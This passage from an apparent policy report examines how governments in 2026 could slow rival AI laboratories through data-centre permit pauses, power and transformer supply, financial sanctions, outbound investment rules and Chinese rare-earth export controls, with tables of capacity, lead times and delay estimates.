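### Limits on data centres in 2026

Several governments restricted power or permits for data centres in 2026, mainly because of grid strain and local opposition.

Texas has the largest pause. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving connections for new data centres until they had audited every request. Developers had asked to connect up to 474 GW of projects, more than five times the grid's record demand (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Abbott was running for re-election, and one poll had him only a point ahead. In September he told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data-centre permits as well (Enerdata, 2026,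 *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns*). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December, so the pause would last about four months (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

New York introduced a one-year moratorium on new data centres in July (*'I wouldn't call it panic'*, Long and Webb, 2026). Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. These measures mostly leave existing sites alone. A New York bill, on hold during the moratorium, would make large data centres buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 and might affect existing sites too, according to *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*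 (Burns, 2026).

The clearest case of a host country delaying a foreign AI company is in Australia. In November, the state of Queensland told a local council to wait 60 business days, or about three months, before deciding on a 1.44 GW campus for Anthropic. The state was still writing its data centre rules and considering whether to take over the decision, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). There is no sign that Queensland wanted to slow Anthropic's research or that another government had asked it to.

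A host that did want to slow a project could use the same procedure and blame the grid. But so many ordinary data centres face the same obstacles that the project's owner might not realize the delay was meant as a message unless the host explained it privately.

Local refusals can also move a project elsewhere instead of stopping it. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, largely to save power and land, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. A laboratory that needs one very large site has fewer alternatives, but it can look in several countries at once.

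The Texas audit could be more useful to a sender as a source of information. Developers have to disclose who owns and finances each project, and the state can refuse to connect those that do not, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). A host country could also ask for tenants' names, which would help it find hidden customers.

### Electricity supply in the United States and China

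China has more than three times as much generating capacity as the United States, and in 2025 it added about ten times as much.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | Roughly 1,300 GW | 4,160 GW in October 2026 |
| Added in 2025 | 53 GW | 543 GW |
| More recent additions | 86 GW planned for 2026 | About 410 GW in the year to October 2026 |
| Yearly electricity | About 4,390 terawatt-hours generated (2026 forecast) | 10,368 terawatt-hours used (2025) |

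The American capacity additions come from the federal Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), and the generation forecast comes from EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026). For China, the current capacity figure comes from Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), the 2025 additions from Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026), and the consumption figure from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The capacity figures are not fully comparable because the Chinese ones include rooftop solar panels and the American ones include batteries.

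Capacity figures also overstate how much power a data centre could use at any given hour, because most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind. But China added about 93 GW of coal and gas power in 2025, more than the United States added from all sources.

A site that drew 1.2 GW all year would use about 0.1 percent of China's electricity, compared with about 0.25 percent of America's. China's power stations ran 214 fewer hours on average in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. This is partly because solar panels and wind turbines run fewer hours than coal plants, but it also suggests China has been adding capacity faster than it needs to.

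### Why cutting China's fuel would achieve little

Non-fossil sources make up 62 percent of China's generating capacity, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026), and a fuel embargo would not affect them. Fossil fuels produce more than half of the country's electricity, but most of that comes from coal, which China mostly mines itself. Gas, which China imports in large quantities, generates only a few percent of its electricity.

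Even a severe electricity shortage would not necessarily affect AI. By the estimate used earlier, China will have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents within its borders by the end of 2026. If each needed 2.5 kilowatts including cooling, a generous allowance for Huawei's less efficient chips, together they would draw less than 9 GW, which is under 1 percent of China's average electricity consumption. The government could ration electricity to factories and homes and still fully supply a favoured laboratory, as long as the local power lines could carry the load.

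An embargo that did cause shortages would harm hospitals and households long before it stopped a training run. Chinese leaders would probably see it as an attack on the whole economy, so it would be much more likely than a chip ban to lead to escalation.

Withholding power equipment from China would also achieve little. China makes more transformers than any other country and most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. It has relied more on foreign technology for large gas turbines, but it can run data centres on coal, hydroelectric, nuclear, solar and wind power instead. China's projects are more exposed when they rent computing power abroad, where the host country controls the grid connection.

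### Where American projects are more exposed

American developers have less spare power and rely more on imported equipment. In its auction for 2028 and 2029, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, secured 6,831 megawatts less than it needs for reliable supply, EconoTimes reports. That gap is more than five times New Carlisle's estimated peak draw. Harvard researchers estimated that the 403 large data centres they identified used only about 1.8 percent of US electricity in the year to April 2025, according to *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026). The difficulty is getting a very large amount of power to one place quickly, which takes several kinds of equipment.

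| Equipment | Use at a data centre | Main supplying countries | Delivery time for US buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Lower the voltage of power from the grid | South Korea, Mexico and European countries | About two and a half years on average in 2025, and up to four years in 2026 |
| Gas turbines | Generate power on site or nearby | United States, Germany and Japan | Several years for large models ordered in 2025 |
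| Switchgear | Connects circuits and isolates faults | European countries, United States, Japan, South Korea and China | Often a year or more for high-voltage units |
| Batteries | Cover short outages and smooth sudden changes in demand | China, followed by South Korea and Japan | Usually months |

The transformer times come from the research firm Wood Mackenzie and the consultancy PwC. The average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. POWER Magazine reports that the firm's mid-2025 survey found waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine reported PwC's figure of up to four years for high-capacity units. The entries for turbines, switchgear and batteries are rougher estimates.

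The United States imports 80 percent of the large power transformers sold there and half of the smaller distribution transformers, according to Distroforge, an unsigned trade blog. But most of the large ones come from American allies and trading partners. To cut off these imports, China would have to persuade South Korea or Mexico to give up a profitable business and anger Washington. South Korea could withhold its transformers on its own if it feared an American project, but it depends on American military protection.

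China could ban battery exports to the United States. Batteries made up 28 percent of the generating capacity that American developers planned to add in 2026, so a ban would slow the grid's expansion. The 55.7 GW of large batteries already in service in September (Voltgrid News, *EIA*, 2026) would keep working. A data centre that could not get Chinese cells could pay more for South Korean or Japanese ones, or for lead-acid batteries and diesel generators as backup.

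Gas turbines give a foreign sender little leverage over the United States, because one of the three leading makers, GE Vernova, is American. The other two are Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Turbines are still scarce, and *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) lists their supply among the obstacles to new fossil-fuel power stations. The shortage matters because developers that cannot get a grid connection often turn to gas. SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW for Colossus 3, a proposed site in Arizona where gas turbines may supply power until the grid is ready, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

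### The delay from losing one supplier

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The average wait for a large transformer is longer than that, so developers must be ordering transformers before they start building, buying other customers' places in the queue, or finding substitutes. A developer that lost its supplier late in construction and had to join the back of the queue would wait two and a half years or more. If it had billions of dollars' worth of chips standing idle, it would pay a great deal to avoid that wait.

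Suppose a laboratory is about to open a site that will double its computing power, and a foreign supplier refuses to deliver the transformers. The table applies the two earlier delay formulas at the illustrative growth rates, and the higher figures account for slower algorithmic progress.

| Site | Immediate effect | Delay to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Already running | None, unless a transformer fails | None at first |
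| Nearly finished, with half its transformers missing | A quarter less computing power than planned | 1.4 to 2.5 months |
| Nearly finished, with all its transformers missing | Half the planned computing power | 3.3 to 6 months |
| Planned, with nothing yet ordered | A longer queue for equipment | Little, if the developer can outbid other buyers |

These delays apply only if the developer finds no replacement in the meantime. If it rents gas turbines or takes transformers from another building site after six weeks, the project loses at most about six weeks. The lower figures would also halve if research moved twice as fast, the pace METR estimated for Anthropic.

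A running site is much less exposed because transformers usually last for decades. If it has ten large ones, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, it has about a 10 percent chance of losing at least one that year. If the operator had no spare and lost a tenth of its computing power, the project would fall behind by two to four weeks.

Losing a supplier would mostly hurt customers other than the AI sites still being planned. The five largest sites that Epoch AI expects by 2028 would draw about 11 to 13 GW in total, including cooling, while American developers planned to add 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026 alone. AI companies can usually pay more for a transformer than a solar farm or a small-town utility can, and a government that considered the project vital could order suppliers to fill its orders first. A foreign supplier would cause the most delay by cancelling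 a delivery just before a site opened, but it would have to know which of its transformers were going there.

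## Financial sanctions and limits on investment

An AI company can outbid a small-town utility for an electrical transformer only while it has the money. A state can try to cut off that money by forbidding investors to provide it or by making banks refuse to transfer it.

The United States has the strongest tools of this kind because so much of the world's trade and lending is in dollars. Most dollar payments between foreign companies pass through accounts at American banks, which must obey American law. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in penalties for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

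### Four financial measures, from mild to severe

| Measure | Who must obey | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on buying listed securities | Americans | Purchases of the company's traded shares and bonds | Ordinary business with the company |
| Outbound investment rules | Americans and foreign companies they control | New private stakes, joint ventures and some loans | Purchases of traded shares; ordinary sales |
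| Full blocking | Americans, and foreigners whose payments pass through the United States | Nearly all payments and dealings | Payments in other currencies between foreigners |
| Secondary sanctions | Foreign banks and companies that want access to the US market | Payments those banks would have handled | Business with banks that have no American ties |

The US Treasury keeps a list of Chinese companies whose traded shares and bonds Americans may not buy. It added the AI company SenseTime in December 2021, days before the company was due to go public in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the share sale, excluded American investors, and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

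An asset freeze prevents a company from using property in the United States or held by Americans. Full blocking also forbids Americans to do new business with the company, and it extends to any firm at least half owned by blocked parties. Foreign banks often go further than the law requires because they don't want trouble with their American partners. After the United States blocked Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, in 2020, she said she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account.

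Secondary sanctions make foreign banks more cautious by explicitly threatening them with penalties. In December 2023, President Biden authorized penalties on foreign banks that handled significant payments for Russia's military industry. Many Chinese banks soon began to delay or refuse Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods, even though the United States had not cut off any large Chinese bank.

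### American limits on investment in Chinese AI

Biden ordered the first general limits on American investment in Chinese technology in August 2023, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) explains the rules, which bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. The Treasury does not review deals in advance or publish a list of forbidden companies, so investors have to find out for themselves what a Chinese company is developing. An investor who misjudges this can face a civil fine of up to twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury can force the investor to sell.

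Some deals are illegal, while others only require the investor to notify the Treasury within 30 days of completion. For AI, which rule applies depends on the system's purpose and on how many computing operations its developer used to train it. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing both rules with a ban on investing in any company in China that develops an AI system.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
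|---|---|---|
| AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| AI trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban | Ban |
| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations, or meant for certain uses such as controlling robots | Notification | Ban |
| Any other AI system | No requirement | Ban |

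Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual method of estimation, so at the end of 2024 the model would have been in the notification tier unless DeepSeek meant it for a forbidden use. If the company's training compute then grew fivefold a year, its next models would have crossed into the banned tier within about eight months. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

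The proposal would carry out the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed in December 2025. Congress wanted to stop American money from helping adversaries with military modernization, surveillance and human rights abuses, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Congress did not mention a bid for superintelligence. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) points out that the proposal would ban investments that otherwise need only a notification if the company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then, the thresholds apply.

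The current US rule and the proposed one both leave large gaps. The current rule lets Americans buy publicly traded shares and put up to $2 million into a foreign fund that invests in Chinese AI. The proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*.

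The proposal tries to close one gap that the start-up Manus exposed. Manus began in China and moved its legal home to Singapore. Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury then struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by the American firm Benchmark Capital. The new rule would cover any company that a Chinese person or organization can direct, wherever it is registered. Beijing also objected to Manus's American ties and blocked its sale to Meta. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) describes Chinese rules, in force since June, that let officials review capital, technology and staff leaving the country.

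### Where Chinese developers get their money

American investors used to matter a great deal to Chinese AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they took part in deals worth $40.2 billion between 2015 and 2021, or 37 percent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised. Those deals included money from other investors, so the American share was smaller. Some American firms withdrew before the rules took effect. Sequoia Capital, for example, announced in 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm, now called HongShan.

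Chinese money has since paid for most of the growth. DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion from outside investors. According to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026), the commercial investors accepted no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years, while the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund received voting rights and could sell at any time. DeepSeek reportedly wanted the money to keep its researchers from leaving for rivals. It plans to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027.

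Alibaba, Moonshot's largest early backer, paid about $800 million for a 36 percent stake in 2024, partly in credit for its cloud services. A parent company or large shareholder like Alibaba can supply computing power directly. Alibaba also has its own cash, and said in early 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

After the United States blacklisted Z.AI, the company raised money from local governments and then from the stock market. Funds linked to the city of Hangzhou led an investment of more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025, two months after the blacklisting. According to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026), Z.AI was worth about $80 billion by June 2026, roughly 30 times its value before the blacklisting.

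A stock-market listing weakens the American rules, because once Moonshot's shares trade in Hong Kong, an American fund can buy them on the exchange. The money would go to the seller rather than Moonshot, but the added demand would help Moonshot raise money by issuing new shares. Washington could stop American purchases by adding Moonshot to the same securities list as SenseTime, though investors from the Gulf, Europe and China could still buy.

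### What an investment ban costs in information and influence

A government that forbids investment also loses a source of information. An American investor with a seat on a laboratory's board might hear that it planned to automate its research, and might argue against the plan. Officials also learn from investors' notifications which companies are attracting money, and a complete ban would end the notifications about AI. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) records about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, from venture capital firms, banks and individuals.

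But the current rule already bars Americans from buying private stakes in developers of the largest models, so the notifications mostly concern smaller companies. Influence would also be hard to buy. DeepSeek gave its commercial investors no votes, and a laboratory that its government considers vital is unlikely to let foreign shareholders steer it.

The Treasury's main argument for the limits is that investors bring more than money. They can help with management, introduce a start-up to skilled staff and customers, and make later investors more confident in it. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. Investors' help matters most to a young company. A project close to its goal already has its staff, suppliers and reputation, so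 an investment ban is less likely to affect it than to affect the laboratories of five years from now.

### Whether money or chips is the tighter limit

Chinese developers in 2026 are limited more by chips than by money. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion in its summer funding round and raised $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. At about $30,000 per chip, the $3.5 billion would pay for almost 117,000 of Nvidia's H200s, or perhaps half as many if it also had to cover the buildings and equipment to run them. ByteDance and Tencent, both far larger companies, had each received only about 10,000 H200s by August.

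The same is true of rented chips. The November remote-access rule limits unlicensed rentals to Chinese customers to about 330 Nvidia B200s per data centre. Renting that many for a year would cost about $21 million at the late-November price for the similar B300. Moonshot's summer funding was almost 170 times that amount. The Business Times's account of the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot does not mention a shortage of money.

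Money still affects how many chips a laboratory can get, since smugglers have charged up to twice the normal price. If the United States lifted its chip controls, money would limit start-ups more than access to chips would. A one-gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, many times what Moonshot raised. Alibaba could afford much more, and a government that gave priority to one project could pay for almost anything sold in its own currency.

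An investment ban by itself therefore causes little delay. Suppose American investors had supplied a tenth of a laboratory's compute budget, nobody replaced them, and its compute fell by a tenth. Under the earlier delay formulas, the project would fall two to four weeks behind. If the laboratory already had more money than it could spend on chips, there would be no delay.

American developers can buy the best chips but need enormous sums to pay for them. Some of that money comes from abroad. OpenAI, for instance, has raised tens of billions of dollars from the Japanese company SoftBank. China has little influence over Japanese investors, and its currency is used too little in world finance for its banks to enforce a payments ban. If several foreign investors decided on their own that a project was dangerous and withdrew, they could slow construction of its next data centre, though American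 investors might replace them.

### A laboratory under full blocking

Suppose Washington imposes full blocking sanctions on a laboratory in Beijing that has $3 billion, mostly in yuan at Chinese banks. The laboratory earns $1 billion a year, half of it abroad. It has 60 percent of its computing power in China and rents the rest from data centres in Malaysia. Officials often allow a few weeks or months to wind up existing contracts, but no American may begin new business with the laboratory.

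American cloud companies have to close the laboratory's accounts. The Malaysian operators are not American, so they could legally accept payment in ringgit or yuan. They would probably stop serving the laboratory anyway, because they need American chips and Washington can also block companies that materially support a blocked party. The laboratory's contracts with Chinese cloud companies would continue in yuan. Alibaba might hesitate, since its shares trade in New York, but a state-owned cloud company would have less to lose.

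If the laboratory were blocked, Nvidia would have to cancel any orders from it, even if Nvidia already had an export licence. The laboratory could still buy Huawei chips with yuan, and blocking it would not discourage smugglers who were already breaking the law.

The laboratory would lose its revenue from American customers, its sales through Apple's and Google's app stores, and most foreign card payments. Some customers elsewhere could pay by bank transfer in another currency or buy from a reseller. If the laboratory published its model's weights, people could keep using the copies they had. American sanctions law exempts most published information, but it is unclear whether that exemption covers model weights. Even if the laboratory lost all its foreign income, its savings could cover the loss for six years.

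Chinese employees would still receive their salaries in yuan. American citizens and permanent residents would have to resign, wherever they lived. Foreign banks would refuse to handle the share sale for a planned stock-market listing. If that ruined the listing, staff who had accepted shares as part of their pay might also leave.

The laboratory would lose up to 40 percent of its computing power, which would delay it by about two and a half to four and a half months at the illustrative growth rates. Nearly all of that delay would come from losing the Malaysian data centres. The remote-access rule already threatens them, so blocking the laboratory now would add less delay than these figures suggest.

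### Why Washington has not blocked a leading Chinese developer

The United States has threatened to sanction Chinese AI developers, but it is not publicly known to have fully blocked any leading one. On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would examine Chinese open-source models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions on their makers. *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his claim that officials were finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, argued the same day that there was no scenario in which China would drive American companies out of business.

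The threat did not stop investors from backing Moonshot. Its $3.5 billion round was reportedly closing the next day (Jiang, 2026, *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*), so most investors had probably committed their money before Bessent spoke. But a week later the company was seeking more money at a valuation of $50 billion, which suggests that it did not expect the threat to deter investors.

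In October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that invests in AI, along with three related investment entities and the start-up of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted Ding of stealing Google's AI trade secrets. MiraclePlus had given his start-up its first funding in return for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The entries in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, freeze MiraclePlus's funds and prohibit almost all transactions with the sanctioned entities except imports of goods. Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind up certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

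The same legal ground, which requires significant theft of trade secrets, would be harder to use against a leading developer. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential documents, whereas distilling a model may break its owner's terms of service without counting as theft. A president could use broader emergency powers instead, so the law is probably not the main obstacle.

Diplomacy is a more likely explanation. American officials held back blacklistings to protect the trade truce with Beijing, and full blocking would be much harsher. After a trip to Asia with Trump, Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Rhodium Group sees his investment proposal from a month earlier as evidence that competition with China limits how far Trump will trade technology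 controls for deals. Bessent's statement and Rhodium's reading could both be right if the administration is willing to restrict American investors but not to target a famous Chinese company directly.

The cost to the United States would depend on which company it blocked. Few Americans own shares in Moonshot or DeepSeek, so the direct losses from blocking either would be modest, though American firms that pay for their models would have to switch. Alibaba is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and American pension and investment funds own part of it. If Washington blocked it, those funds could not sell their shares without a licence. American banks would lose Alibaba's business, and American merchants who buy through its websites would have to find other suppliers.

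Even then, the yuan payments that keep a laboratory running would continue unless Washington also threatened Chinese banks. One of them, ICBC, is the world's largest bank by assets and trades heavily in US government bonds. A cyberattack on its New York securities unit in November 2023 disrupted part of that market and left the unit temporarily owing an American bank $9 billion. Cutting off the whole of ICBC could do far more damage, including to American companies that receive payments through it.

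Beijing could also protect a favoured laboratory by moving its accounts to a bank with no American business. Washington cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from the American financial system in 2012 for serving Iranian banks, but Kunlun kept handling payments for Iranian oil for years. A laboratory that buys Huawei chips and pays its staff in yuan would need only one such bank.

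## What the target can withhold in return

Beijing can help a sanctioned laboratory by finding it a willing bank, and it can also withhold materials that the sender's industries need. China controls the supply of several metals about as tightly as the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips.

### Where the minerals go

Several countries mine rare earths, a group of 17 metals, but China does most of the separation and purification that manufacturers need. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, terbium and yttrium (cited in Wang 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, on the Chinese news site Guancha). China also produces nearly all the world's gallium and is the leading producer of germanium and graphite.

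| Material | Use in chipmaking and data centres | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium, terbium | Magnets in precision motors and hard drives | Missiles and aircraft |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings in etching machines; heat-resistant coatings in gas turbines | Jet engines |
| Gallium | Power-conversion chips; lasers for optical links | Radar |
| Germanium | Optical fibre; parts for industrial lasers | Infrared sights |
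| Graphite | Backup batteries; furnaces that grow silicon crystals | Rocket parts |

Yttrium has caused the most trouble. Chipmakers carve circuits with plasma, a charged gas that also eats into the etching machine itself. Particles from the damaged parts can fall onto the wafer and ruin chips, so equipment makers coat the parts with yttrium compounds. By September 2026 this once obscure metal was high on the agenda for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, as Home (2026) wrote in *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint*. Tungsten may be next. Chipmakers use it widely, and its supply has also tightened, according to Ma (2026), in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*

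### A licensing system modelled on the American one

Since April 2025, exporters have needed a Chinese licence to ship yttrium, dysprosium, terbium and four other rare earths. Officials decide case by case, so they can reduce shipments without announcing a ban. Wang reports that China sent the United States about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July. Some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence because they fear the goods will reach a forbidden user.

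On 9 October 2025, China extended this system to goods made abroad. Asiae's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* calls this a first for Chinese export controls. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which made the change, resembles American rules in several places.

| Feature | American rules | China's October 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Usually from 25 percent of the value, for goods going to China | From 0.1 percent of the value, for listed magnets, materials and parts |
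| Foreign goods made with the sender's technology | Foreign direct product rule | Listed goods made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology |
| Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | 50 percent ownership, under the Affiliates Rule | 50 percent ownership |
| Advanced chips | Processors of about 16 nanometres or finer; storage chips with 128 or more layers | Processors of 14 nanometres or finer; memory chips with 256 or more layers |

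Suppose a Japanese company builds a $2,000 motor whose magnets contain $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Under the notice, the company would need Beijing's permission to ship the motor to a chip factory in Arizona. Each seller would also have to declare the Chinese content to the next buyer in writing. Chinese inspectors could not stop the shipment in Japan, but the ministry could refuse the company its next supply of dysprosium.

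The notice also provides for case-by-case review of exports for research on AI with potential military uses. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the notice's wording on chips and AI is almost identical to that of the American controls. Chinese officials could therefore use the notice against an American AI project much as Washington uses its own rules against Chinese projects.

### The exchange of autumn 2025

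The American Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, took effect on 29 September 2025. China announced its new controls ten days later. Besides the rules on foreign-made goods, they covered five more rare earths, some battery and graphite products, and industrial diamonds. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Chinese ministry presented its 50 percent ownership test, which mirrors the American one, as a way to prevent evasion. Officials had probably been drafting such detailed notices for longer than ten days, so the Affiliates Rule may have affected their timing more than their content.

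President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November, but he and Xi instead reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Under the terms listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend its October controls, issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, along with measures against Chinese shipping, and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) says the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for the Chinese mineral concessions.

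The main Chinese provisions on foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December, so Beijing gave up a threat it had not yet carried out. The White House said the general licences amounted to removing the controls China had imposed since 2023. But China kept its April 2025 licensing requirements for seven rare earths, and yttrium became much scarcer outside China during the truce.

### The June 2026 counter-listing

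The United States and China still took smaller measures against each other during the truce. After the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, China put ten American companies on its export control list. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who called the listing a response to the Pentagon's move. The order took effect on 22 June. It bars Chinese exporters from selling the ten companies dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and bars anyone in any country from passing them such goods made in China.

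China's response was harsher in form than the American action because it restricted exports, which the Pentagon's list does not do. None of the ten companies is an AI developer. The restrictions may have changed little for some of them, such as the military vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense, since China already banned dual-use exports to American military users. They could matter more to MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a rare earth supply outside China and might want Chinese equipment for it.

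### The extension of November 2026

Under Commerce Department regulations, the Affiliates Rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026. Officials extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and on 9 November China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later China also extended, to 27 January, the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept the ban on sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

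Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, said before the meeting that Beijing wanted to prolong what he called a fragile stability (The Business Times, 2026, *AI chips, rare earths and trade*). Two-month extensions serve that purpose, but they also let each side restore its controls almost immediately. Neither suspension covers the chip bills attached to the defence bill, so Congress could upset the arrangement by passing them.

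### Putting a price on a project

While the Affiliates Rule and China's October mineral controls are both suspended, subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies can keep buying American goods. In effect, China avoids the rule by holding back the controls. A government that expected its AI project to bring lasting dominance would gladly make that trade.

A sender that feared the project itself would want a different bargain, in which it lifts the restriction only when the project stops. The 2025 deal makes a promise of relief easier to believe, because Washington showed that it could suspend a control within two weeks of an agreement. But Beijing learned that it could win relief by threatening mineral supplies, without stopping any AI work. To get the project stopped, Washington would have to refuse to trade relief for minerals and accept the resulting shortages.

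Those shortages already affect American politics. Wang cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that one large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a month in revenue because it could not get Chinese export licences. The White House raised the company's case with Beijing. In September, Japanese officials urged large American companies to press Washington to negotiate for more supplies. Companies facing such shortages have good reason to lobby against any new measure that might anger China.

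American officials have held back some measures for fear of such a reaction, including the blacklisting of DeepSeek, but have gone ahead with others. When American negotiators asked about rare earths in a call on 6 November, the Chinese side raised recent US restrictions instead. Nine days later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Officials may have judged this rule worth the risk, or expected Beijing to value the truce too much to end it.

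The same retaliation can deter one government and not another, depending on what each has at stake. Suppose a restriction is worth 30 units to a government that wants to protect its commercial lead, and retaliation would do it 50 units of harm, so it holds back. If it came to believe that the rival project threatened its survival, the restriction might be worth 500, and it would go ahead. Washington's caution in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how it would act if it feared for its survival.

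### China as the sender

If Beijing feared an American project, its mineral controls could only slow the arrival of new chips, and would not affect those the laboratory already had. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of these chips and their memory, so a ban on exports to the United States alone would not reach the most important suppliers. China banned gallium and germanium sales to the United States from December 2024 until November 2025, and American AI companies kept expanding throughout.

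The rare earth controls offer the best evidence of how quickly a wider squeeze would work.

| Date | Time since licensing began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Less than two months | Ford closes a Chicago factory for a week for lack of magnets |
| February 2026 | 10 months | Two North American companies that make yttrium coatings have paused some production |
| August 2026 | 16 months | Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese supplier of coating materials, has no yttrium to spare for Chinese customers |
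| November 2026 | 19 months | The Japanese memory chipmaker Kioxia reports no interruption |

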